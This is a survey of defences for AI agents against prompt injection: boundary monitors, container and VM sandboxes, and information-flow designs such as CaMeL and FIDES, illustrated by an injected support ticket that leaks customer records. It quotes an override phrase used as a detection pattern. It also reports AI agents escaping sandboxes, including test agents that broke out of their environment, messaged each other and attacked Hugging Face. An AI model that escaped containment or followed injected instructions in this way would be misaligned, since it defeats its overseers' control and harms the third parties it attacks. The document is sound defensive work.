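SoundGate depends on a developer to identify the consequential tools. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence by running the whole agent in a small virtual machine, with a monitor that checks what crosses the machine's boundary. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent wrote all reach that boundary as file operations or network requests, so the monitor can check an effect without identifying which of them caused it, and nobody has to modify the agent.

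The design guarantees that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold however the agent behaves, provided that there are no unmonitored channels, the host and monitor work correctly, and the language model's provider doesn't collude with the attacker.

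Kairos can hold back an action's effects while the agent keeps working. It writes file changes to a temporary copy that only the agent sees. If the agent sends a request that would change something elsewhere, Kairos holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. It can't hold a request to fetch a page this way, because the agent needs the contents, so it decides whether to allow the request before sending it.

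Holding helps when an action looks harmless until its consequences appear. In one of the paper's examples, an outsider's set-up guide tells a programming agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing all of them would disrupt ordinary work. Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The policy refuses that request. A reviewer now has evidence of what the script does and discards it.

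The policy is a short file that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive that data. Kairos releases an effect if the values that direct it, such as a recipient's address, match something from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to receive the data. It refuses whatever an explicit rule forbids and sends everything else to the reviewer, which can be a person or a language model. The reviewer can't overturn a refusal.

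On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent and 2.7% of the time against the same agent with Kairos. When there was no attack, the agent with Kairos completed 85.1% of its tasks, about as many as without a defence. A strict version of Kairos that refused everything the policy couldn't approve stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. The policy therefore provides most of the protection, while holding effects and consulting a reviewer let the agent stay useful.

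Hempel and colleagues didn't measure these figures at the virtual machine's boundary. AgentDojo's tools are simulations inside one program, so their effects never cross that boundary. The researchers used an adapter that turned each simulated call into an event for the monitor, with the tool's name and arguments. The real boundary receives only file operations and web requests, so its rules can express less. To apply the shop's policy there, someone would have to work out which part of a request to Slack names the channel. The researchers did time the real boundary, which added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each web request.

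Holding changes also reduces task completion more as tasks get longer. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent under attack completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos, compared with a published figure of 55.5% for an undefended agent. Kairos can discard a held change, but it can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's context, so it has to tell the agent that the action never happened and rely on the agent to adjust its plan.

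The list of channels matters as much for Kairos as it does for SoundGate. Kairos treats traffic to the model's supplier as internal, and it logs and releases this traffic without applying the policy. The attack on Claude Cowork used this kind of connection with the attacker's own key, and it didn't need the supplier to collude. A similar upload would pass Kairos's boundary as Hempel and colleagues describe it, unless the operator also checked whose key each request carried.

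## Confining the agent with operating-system isolation

Kairos inspects whatever crosses the edge of a virtual machine. Simpler isolation inspects very little and instead keeps resources out of the agent's reach. The operating system can do this without any information about customers, channels or tool calls, because every program depends on it for files, processes and network connections. An attempt to write a forbidden file fails whether the agent uses its file tool, its shell or a script it wrote, provided that all three run inside the boundary.

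### What the operating system can enforce

A container starts without the host's files, and its operator chooses which directories to mount, or make visible inside it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to running Claude Code on confidential security reports, describes the result on Linux, where a sandboxed command that tries to read the user's cloud credentials gets the error "No such file or directory". An operator can also make a mount read-only. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic added a mode in which the agent may write files but not delete them.

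Inside the boundary, the agent should run as a user without administrator rights. NanoClaw's *Security model* describes how Cohen's framework does this. Linux divides the administrator's powers into separate capabilities, and NanoClaw drops all of them whenever it starts a container. It also stops processes from gaining new privileges later, and limits how many can run so that a runaway script can't exhaust the machine's resources.

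Network rules determine which addresses the agent can reach. Many sandboxes send traffic through a proxy with a list of approved addresses, but some programs ignore the setting that tells them to use it. An operator can stop those programs from bypassing the proxy by putting the container on an internal network that has no route to the internet and where the container can reach only the proxy. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can easily escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

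The operator can also keep passwords and access keys outside the boundary. NanoClaw stores them in a vault on the host, and a gateway adds the right key to each request after the request leaves the container. If a tool requires a key in a local file, the file contains a placeholder. A manipulated agent can still use the key through the gateway, but it can't copy or share it. Isolation alone doesn't provide this protection. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that an agent with too many permissions still holds every key its owner gave it, even inside a container.

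### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. All the containers on a machine share that kernel, so a serious flaw in it can let a process escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs under a hypervisor, which provides simulated hardware. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel gains control of the virtual machine, but usually needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the host.

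Pillar Security compared 14 sandbox products for programming agents. One container product started in about 90 milliseconds, and one based on micro VMs (small, fast-starting virtual machines) took about 150. Because the products come from different companies, the gap doesn't show exactly how much time the extra kernel adds, but it suggests that start-up time is no longer a strong reason to choose containers. gVisor, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code on its servers, is a middle option that intercepts system calls before they reach the host's kernel. This exposes less of the kernel to attack, but the isolation then depends on gVisor itself being correct.

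Docker, whose software made containers popular, argues that a shared kernel was acceptable when the people running a container had written and reviewed the code inside it. An agent may run code that nobody has reviewed. In TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says that companies usually leave a container unchanged once it is built, whereas agents try to install packages, edit files and start databases. Docker has a micro VM product to promote, but its point about the shared kernel is still valid.

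Isolating an agent in a virtual machine can make it harder to monitor. Companies that evaluated Anthropic's Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### NanoClaw's case for building isolation in

Cohen objects to application-level checks because they depend on the agent being basically cooperative. NanoClaw's documentation assumes instead that prompt injection eventually succeeds, and that the agent then behaves as if the attacker had written its instructions. The designer's job is therefore to limit what such an agent can reach.

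NanoClaw creates each agent's container for a session and destroys it afterwards. Cohen contrasts these separate containers with OpenClaw's optional sandbox, in which all agents share one container. There, an agent that answers a family group chat could read files belonging to the same owner's work agent. NanoClaw keeps the two agents' files and conversation histories separate.

An agent in a NanoClaw container can't give itself access to more of the host's files. The list of directories that may be mounted is in a file outside the project, where no container can reach it. If the file doesn't exist, NanoClaw refuses all additional mounts. It always refuses to mount some sensitive locations, such as the directory that usually holds a user's SSH keys, and it accepts changes to an agent's mounts only from the host. This is an advantage over OpenClaw's security plugins, which a single malicious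 instruction might uninstall.

Cohen keeps the codebase small so that people can review it, and he estimates that a competent developer could read it in an afternoon. Owners add features through "skills", which in NanoClaw are instructions and working code that a programming agent merges into their copy. An owner who doesn't use WhatsApp therefore doesn't have to trust the WhatsApp code. However, the container boundary also depends on Docker and the host's kernel, which are too large to read in an afternoon.

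Despite Cohen's criticism of allowlists and confirmation prompts, NanoClaw uses both. It has rules about who may message an agent, and it asks an administrator before an agent installs a package or connects to a new tool server. It refuses the request if it can't reach one. The operator can also require approval each time an agent uses a particular credential. The gateway then holds the request and shows the administrator part of its contents. These checks run on the host or in the gateway, so a compromised agent can't rewrite them. Cohen's argument is therefore more convincing against checks inside the agent's own process than against permission checks in general. His more recent advice fits this reading. The Enterprise AI Show's *Securing AI Agents in the Enterprise* summarises an interview in which he recommends micro VMs together with a gateway that enforces policy, audit logs and human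 approvals.

### Whether the agent can escape

Cohen's February 2026 claim that the agent "can't escape" its container "regardless of configuration" is too strong. Configuration matters because an agent with access to Docker's control socket could use it to start a new container with the host's files mounted. NanoClaw's developers deliberately keep that socket out of the container. Even a well-configured container depends on a kernel that might have an undiscovered flaw. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved, but doesn't specify what kind of sandbox.

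Two weeks later, Cohen (2026) effectively qualified the claim in *Run NanoClaw in Docker Sandboxes with One Command*, announcing that NanoClaw could now run inside Docker's micro VMs. An agent that "somehow broke out of its container" would still face the virtual machine's boundary, which is useful only if a container can fail.

The two companies described the arrangement differently. Cohen said that all of an owner's containers run inside one micro VM, which protects the host, while Docker (2026) said that each agent gets its own. If Cohen's description is right, an agent that escapes its container might reach the files of other agents in the same virtual machine.

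By October 2026, NanoClaw's documentation gave the Docker container as the isolation boundary and stated that there was "no micro-VM or alternative sandbox runtime". An August release moved the container software behind a replaceable driver, so a developer could in principle add a micro VM. Anyone who chose NanoClaw because of the March announcement should check which boundary their installation has.

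An attacker may not need the agent to escape its container. The agent's workspace and memory files persist after NanoClaw destroys the container, and NanoClaw warns in its current documentation that instructions an attacker plants there can influence every later session. This contradicts Cohen, who wrote that nothing an agent does can persist, because the host's application code is read-only. The software inside the container can also be vulnerable. In July 2026, NanoClaw (2026) announced a partnership with Echo, a company that rebuilds software without known flaws, and acknowledged that isolation does not protect an agent from an unpatched browser or file reader. A malicious web page that exploits one could take over the agent's accounts without leaving the container.

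### Isolation added to existing products

NanoClaw used containers from the start, but the same kernel features can also confine agents that didn't. NVIDIA launched NemoClaw in March 2026 to make OpenClaw safer for businesses. It runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, which itself runs in a Docker container, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia NemoClaw, JFrog shore up OpenClaw security*. NemoClaw automatically configures Landlock, a Linux security module, to restrict file access; seccomp to filter system calls; and a separate network namespace to restrict connections (NVIDIA, 2026). The agent can write only to two directories, and its requests to the language model pass through OpenShell's gateway. NemoClaw was added to OpenClaw after it was built, and Landlock relies on the Linux Security Modules hooks, which were likewise added to Linux later.

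OpenShell blocks connections to destinations the operator hasn't approved and shows the operator the request. It keeps most credentials outside the sandbox, although NVIDIA notes that WhatsApp session credentials stay inside. NVIDIA also notes that the limits OpenShell can enforce vary between host systems. As of June 2026, NemoClaw also prevents changes to OpenClaw's configuration directory, which should make it harder for a manipulated agent to turn off OpenClaw's own checks.

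Those checks still matter, because NemoClaw doesn't replace them. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* is unusually clear about this. NemoClaw leaves all application-layer security to OpenClaw, including:

- detecting prompt injection
- deciding which tools the agent may use, and when a person must approve
- controlling who can message the agent
- limiting which earlier messages the agent can see
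- scanning new skills and extensions for malicious code
- auditing OpenClaw's own settings

OpenClaw detects prompt injection partly by searching for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". The attacker's request for customer records "for the audit" contains no such phrase. OpenClaw also marks text from web pages as untrusted, which may help, but the model can still follow instructions in that text.

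Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code for a different reason, to reduce permission prompts. At launch, the agent could read files without approval but needed it to write, run commands or use the network. Within weeks, users had started to tire of the prompts, and they approved about 93% of them. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that lets commands write inside the project and blocks network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't directly measure protection against attacks, but fewer prompts should make it easier for users to read the ones that remain.

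Anthropic explains that this sandbox restricts only Claude Code's shell commands, while the built-in file tools, tool servers and hooks run directly on the host. Li and colleagues found a file write that the file tool refused and the shell allowed. The sandbox could create the opposite problem by stopping a shell command from reading a password file that the file tool can still open. Apache Magpie's developers therefore use separate permission rules to keep the file tools away from sensitive paths. A user can isolate all of these components by running the whole of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

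Another weakness is that a privileged process outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no such process, because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because they were hard to audit and some needed programs on the host. Anthropic considers the security effect of moving the loop minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. Still, Anthropic tightened Claude Code's isolation after launch and loosened Cowork's, so a product's original design may not reflect its current isolation.

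OpenAI's Codex CLI has a built-in sandbox. According to *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026), it uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, the same mechanisms Anthropic used for Claude Code. The kernel enforces a file restriction the same way whether the developers planned it or added it after complaints about permission prompts. Products differ in how much of the agent runs inside the sandbox and who can make exceptions.

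A team can also add isolation without waiting for the framework's developers. The open-source tool Nono applies Landlock limits that last as long as the agent's process, and it can give each tool call its own narrow permissions. In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, Geiger (2026) argues that no single sandbox covers every threat and recommends combining OpenShell with Red Hat's sandboxed containers, which run workloads in lightweight virtual machines. Geiger works for Red Hat, but NVIDIA's own list supports his argument.

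### The shop's assistant in a container

Suppose the shop moves its support assistant into a well-configured container. The assistant runs as an unprivileged user and can't see any staff files. The database password and Slack key are in a vault outside the container. Network rules let the assistant reach only the gateway, which forwards requests to the customer database, Slack and the model's provider.

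The attacker submits the ticket, requesting that every customer record be posted in the contractors' channel. The assistant queries the database and then sends the list to Slack. It is allowed to reach both, and the gateway adds the database password and the Slack key. The assistant hasn't opened a forbidden file, gained a privilege or contacted an unknown address, so none of the limits blocks the leak.

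NanoClaw's documentation acknowledges this gap. A compromised agent can still message anyone on its list of destinations and leak a conversation into another chat it legitimately serves. Docker is less careful in its announcement, which claims that a micro VM makes it practical to turn off an agent's permission prompts because the effects are "fully confined". That may be true of damage to the host, but a message to Slack leaves the micro VM as soon as the agent sends it.

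The container does stop the attacker from stealing the Slack key for later use or reading a colleague's files. It also stops them from sending the shop's customer list to their own server, but only if the operator has turned on what NanoClaw calls egress lockdown, which restricts the container's network access. NanoClaw's containers have normal internet access by default because some tools can't work through its gateway. With lockdown on, NanoClaw refuses to start an agent if it can't set up the restricted network.

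Isolation can also help prevent the original leak if the shop divides the work. One agent could read tickets and look up orders, while another, in its own container, posts depot notices for the drivers and never receives customer data. The first agent would have a Slack account that can post only in the warehouse channel and a database account that returns only the ticket-writer's orders. Slack and the database would then block the attack, and the container would keep the agent from finding other credentials that get around their limits. Teleport sells access control, and its *Secure Agent Environment* likewise says that without a sandbox, an agent can find credentials and connections that bypass the access checks.

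### OpenAI's containment failure in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped its test environments and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were being tested on their ability to exploit software. They ran in isolated virtual computers, many without internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software packages. That service had its own internet connection.

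The boundary failed at the shared package service. Agents found flaws in it and used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. By Anderson's standard, the service was part of the sandbox boundary, because it could reach the internet and the agents could not. It also went against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimise the mechanisms that all users share.

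OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. One of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know what it meant. They removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, but by 8 July the agents had found other ways through. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. Similarly, in Anderson's study, a second attack on a large commercial system succeeded after its owners had fixed the known flaws.

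The incident also bears on Cohen's claim. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents started from a single container on Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level or host-level access across several groups of machines. This shows that capable agents can get past container boundaries in real deployments, but not that these agents could have escaped from NanoClaw, because the container belonged to a different system with its own configuration.

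OpenAI has since built network controls meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. It is still working on more isolated sandboxes for untrusted code and investing in automation that uses its own models to test these boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires software that monitors the model's written reasoning during all training and testing that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But its investigators had improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident, so a different kind of failure might be harder to catch.

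Unlike the shop's assistant, these agents were highly capable, had reduced safeguards, and had the task of exploiting software. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Measures that influence the model can therefore help a lot, but a company running very large numbers of agents would still need a boundary for the remaining cases.

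Anthropic found a weak spot in its own products similar to OpenAI's package service. Hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor proved dependable, but a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed in Cowork. Standard isolation software has been attacked and repaired for years, whereas the services that connect a sandbox to the outside are often new or shared. A team that isolates an agent should list every service the agent can reach, including the package server and the credential gateway, and test what an attacker could do after taking over each one.

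## Designing the agent so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions

The shop's assistant needs both the database and Slack to do its job, so isolation didn't stop the customer-list leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a similar example: if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected prompt can still make it send sensitive data in a plausible message. Another approach is to change the agent loop. The framework can keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions, or it can record that the model has read such text and restrict what the agent does next.

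### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other text that might contain an attack, and it has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and keeps untrusted text in variables.

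If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model plans the whole job without reading the email, so nothing in the email can change the plan. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can verify that it comes from a fixed list, such as a set of categories.

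Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also try to persuade the user to copy and paste the malicious text, which the privileged model would then treat as a request.

Two years later, CaMeL's developers found another gap in the Dual LLM pattern, which protects the choice of actions but not the values that go into them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the gap with an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract them. If an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the quarantined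 model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

### CaMeL's plan and interpreter

CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal that builds on it, describes the parts in some detail. They work together like this:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen any outside data at this point.
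2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, stating its sources and who may read it. It also tracks which values derive from which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

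Suppose the shop gives CaMeL the fixed request "answer this delivery enquiry" and treats the customer's ticket as untrusted data. Some enquiries concern the warehouse and others the outside drivers, so the privileged model writes a program that chooses the channel from the ticket:

```
ticket  = get_ticket()
order   = ask_quarantined("Find the order number", ticket)
channel = ask_quarantined("Which channel handles this?", ticket)
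record  = read_database(order)
send_slack_message(channel, text=record)
```

The attacker's ticket tells the assistant to post every customer record to the `contractor-updates` channel. The quarantined model reads the ticket and may follow the instruction, but it can only return values. If the program requires an order number in a fixed format, the attacker can't use that value to request the whole table, though he might name another customer's order. He can also make the quarantined model return `contractor-updates` as the channel.

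The interpreter now reaches the last line. The value `record` came from the customer database, and only shop staff may read it. After the interpreter has worked out the arguments, and before it contacts Slack, the policy function for `send_slack_message` compares the permitted readers with the channel's members. It denies the call because the members include outside drivers. A Dual LLM controller that didn't track the value's source and permitted readers would have sent the message.

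CaMeL guarantees that outside text can change the values in the program but not its steps, and that no call runs unless a policy accepts the values it uses. This assumes that the user's request is honest, the tools behave as described, and the policies and interpreter are correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that Python makes the interpreter's correctness hard to establish. Python programs can change a variable's type, jump elsewhere when an error occurs, and inspect their own structure, which makes it difficult to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

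Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark, with "comparable task performance". *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such designs reduce task completion by up to 30% on the same benchmark. That figure is a worst case covering both CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES system, so it may not describe CaMeL itself.

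### FIDES and its labels

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model acts, reads the result and decides again. It attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data.

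When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets their combined label, written ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y). It is untrusted if either x or y is, and its permitted readers are those who may read both:

readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if only Ana and the staff may read Ana's order, and only Ben and the staff may read Ben's, then only the staff may read a message based on both. Nobody can tell exactly which inputs influenced a language model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the model's context.

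FIDES checks these labels against two main rules before a tool call. The trusted-action rule requires that no untrusted text influenced the decision to make the call. The permitted-flow rule requires that every recipient be allowed to read the data. Kolluri and colleagues apply the trusted-action rule to most consequential calls, but allow a call that sends data if it satisfies either rule.

In the shop, suppose the model reads the attacker's ticket in full, so its context becomes untrusted. It follows the attacker's instructions and requests every customer record. The query goes through if the shop has classed reading the database as harmless, and the rows arrive with a label that lets only staff read them. The model then tries to post the list in `contractor-updates`. FIDES refuses the call because it fails both the trusted-action rule, since the ticket made the context untrusted, and the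 permitted-flow rule, since the drivers in that channel aren't staff. A message to `warehouse` about the order would go through, because everyone in that channel is staff.

Labels can become too restrictive as the context grows. Once the model has read one untrusted email, every later decision in the task counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore uses the Dual LLM pattern's variables, but only for data that would make the context's label more restrictive. For instance, the model can still read a ticket's trusted timestamp while the customer's text stays in a variable. If it needs something from that text, it can either query a quarantined model or read the text itself and accept a more restrictive label.

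This also improves on the shop's third draft policy, which required a person's approval for any message to the drivers after a customer lookup. If FIDES keeps the customer's record in a variable, the model never reads it. The model can then tell the drivers, without approval, that a depot closes at three, because the notice doesn't derive from the record.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With its rules switched on, they found no successful attacks, compared with 152 against an undefended agent. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing prevented the model from reading untrusted variables and then acting on them. The protection came at a high price in completed tasks, even when nobody was attacking:

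| AgentDojo tasks | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, completion fell from about 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with label checks, which is a much easier comparison. Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o had trouble with variables and sometimes confused them. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were intentional, such as refusing to make a bank transfer that an untrusted file had requested.

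FIDES's result of zero successful attacks also calls for caution. The researchers labelled as untrusted the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, but a real deployment has no list of the fields an attacker will use. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers inspected and rejected. The cases they rejected across all the agents they tested included calls that the rules had blocked, but also Slack messages that the attacker wanted and the rules allowed.

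### Separate applications, early plans and narrower agents

IsolateGPT instead separates applications from one another. According to Michael and Roesner, it gives different language models different jobs and treats other companies' tools as possible attackers, whereas FIDES and CaMeL trust their tools. Users choose permissions much as they do on a phone, such as allowing something once or always, and ordinary code applies their choice to later requests. If the shop connected a courier's tracking tool whose description was malicious, this kind of boundary could keep the tool away from the customer database unless a member of staff agreed to connect them.

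ACE separates planning from execution. *APPA* (2026), which proposes a rival design, describes ACE as checking an abstract plan before the agent carries out a concrete one. For the shop, an abstract plan might be to look up an order, notify the warehouse and answer the customer. Before the agent had called any tool, a checker could reject a plan that sent database records to contractors. Checking this early leaves no half-finished work to undo, but the checker doesn't yet know the order number or the customer's address.

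All these designs give up some flexibility. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) treats this as a deliberate trade-off and examines it in ten case studies, from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents. Its premise, quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. It therefore considers which narrower agents can do useful work safely, and recommends limits that stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

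The shop can accept such limits more easily than most. A support assistant that can only look up the order of the customer who wrote the ticket and send one of a few fixed messages would handle most delivery enquiries. Staff would have to answer unusual complaints. A programming assistant is harder to limit, since people use it because they can't list in advance everything they'll need.

### What the guarantees leave out

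CaMeL and FIDES control what an agent does with untrusted text, but they don't check whether the text is true. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an assistant summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email instructs the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The assistant sends the empty summary to the right person by the right route, without breaking any rule. A customer's false report of a missing parcel would get through too. The shop could require trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision, but then the assistant couldn't pass on anything customers write.

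The approved source of a value can also be wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that if an attacker has compromised the company directory, a monitor can follow its rules perfectly and still allow a report to go to the attacker's address. Labels alone also don't limit how many times an agent may send a message or identify which of several permitted readers the user meant.

FIDES's formal guarantee covers data that passes directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the shop's assistant posts a notice to the drivers only when the database shows a late parcel. Even if the notice contains no customer data, the drivers learn that a parcel is late. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would prevent such inferences, but it would essentially mean refusing every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything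 secret.

Another gap is that the rules may not stop honest mistakes. Under the version that accepts either a trusted decision or a permitted flow, an agent that has read no untrusted text may send data to anyone. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies flow control to agents that operate a web browser, uses the same rule on the grounds that no attacker influenced the decision. This is reasonable as a defence against prompt injection, but it would also let the shop's assistant post the customer list to the drivers if it misunderstood a manager's request. A shop that cares about accidental leaks should require a permitted flow every time and ask a person about exceptions.

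Costa and colleagues saw a similar mistake in a banking test. The user asked the agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the trusted amounts and dates but not the untrusted descriptions, which FIDES had hidden. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo scored the task as a success and the agent broke no rules, although it had never read the description explaining what the payment was for.

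### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A plan written in advance is of little use if the agent has to read something to find out what to do. Kolluri and colleagues state that a CaMeL plan can't depend on the results of tool calls, which rules out requests like "complete the tasks in this email". Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks in AgentDojo as this type, but only 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

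FIDES can handle some of them by limiting what the planning model sees. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and can only answer yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the quarantined model put the meeting's details in a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool without seeing the details. An attacker can turn a no into a yes but can't fit instructions into the answer. The policy has to make an exception for such answers because, strictly speaking, they are still untrusted. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

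PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, uses people to handle more of these tasks. FIDES's planning model isn't given the rules, so it may read an untrusted variable unnecessarily and then be unable to finish the task. PRUDENTIA gives the model the rules for each tool and requires it to justify reading a variable first. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, and endorsement changes the text's label to trusted.

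For example, an email might list ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential action. Without endorsement, the user has to approve each action separately. If he endorses the email, the agent does all ten without asking again, but he is then vouching for every word of the email, including any instruction he overlooked. Approving the actions separately is more tedious, but it lets him check each one. The shop should never endorse a customer's ticket, since a stranger wrote it.

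Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to designs like FIDES. Those comparisons counted a task as failed if a rule blocked an action, but let the undefended agent do anything without asking. In practice, many products require a person's approval for consequential actions. The researchers therefore measured how many tasks each agent could complete without any approval. An agent without labels had to ask before every consequential action, while the others asked only when a rule failed. With OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, the results were:

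| Agent | Tasks completed without asking anyone |
|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

On this measure, the secure designs did much better than the ordinary agent. When people could approve actions, PRUDENTIA also needed far fewer approval requests than FIDES. With the o4-mini model, it made about 19 requests over all the tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

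The benefit depends on what a company would do otherwise. If its staff would have to approve each action, the secure version saves them a good deal of work. If it would let its agent act freely and accept the risk, the secure version will finish fewer jobs alone. No people took part in the experiments. The researchers assumed that a person would approve whatever a successful task required when there was no attack, and would catch and stop any harmful action when there was one.

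PRUDENTIA did best on WASP, a test in which attackers plant instructions on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. It blocked every attack and never needed approval. An undefended agent strayed from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. With every model, PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent, because the planted instructions never reached the planning model. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so WASP doesn't test tasks that require the agent to read what other users have written.

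### Policies and extra model calls

Somebody has to write the labels and rules, and the agent's users may have little say in them. Michael and Roesner observe that CaMeL and FIDES fix their policies in the architecture, although users' needs differ. PRUDENTIA lets the user make exceptions for each request, but Michael and Roesner know of no such extension for CaMeL. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that writing and maintaining policies is a burden. Willison, who otherwise admires CaMeL, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

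Tool suppliers could take over part of this work. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how a tool server can send labels with its results and publish a rule for each tool. One sample rule, for an agent posting in a Teams channel, compares the channel's current members with the people allowed to read the message. If the agent's context is untrusted and some members aren't authorised, the rule requires asking the user and naming those members. The shop needs nearly the same rule for Slack, and a version from the supplier would work for every customer without anyone listing channels by hand.

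Labels based on the source of a text only approximate whether it can be trusted. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label files and issues from public code repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. But a private repository can contain text from strangers. For example, if an employee pastes a customer's complaint into an issue, the agent would treat the complaint as trusted even if an attacker wrote it.

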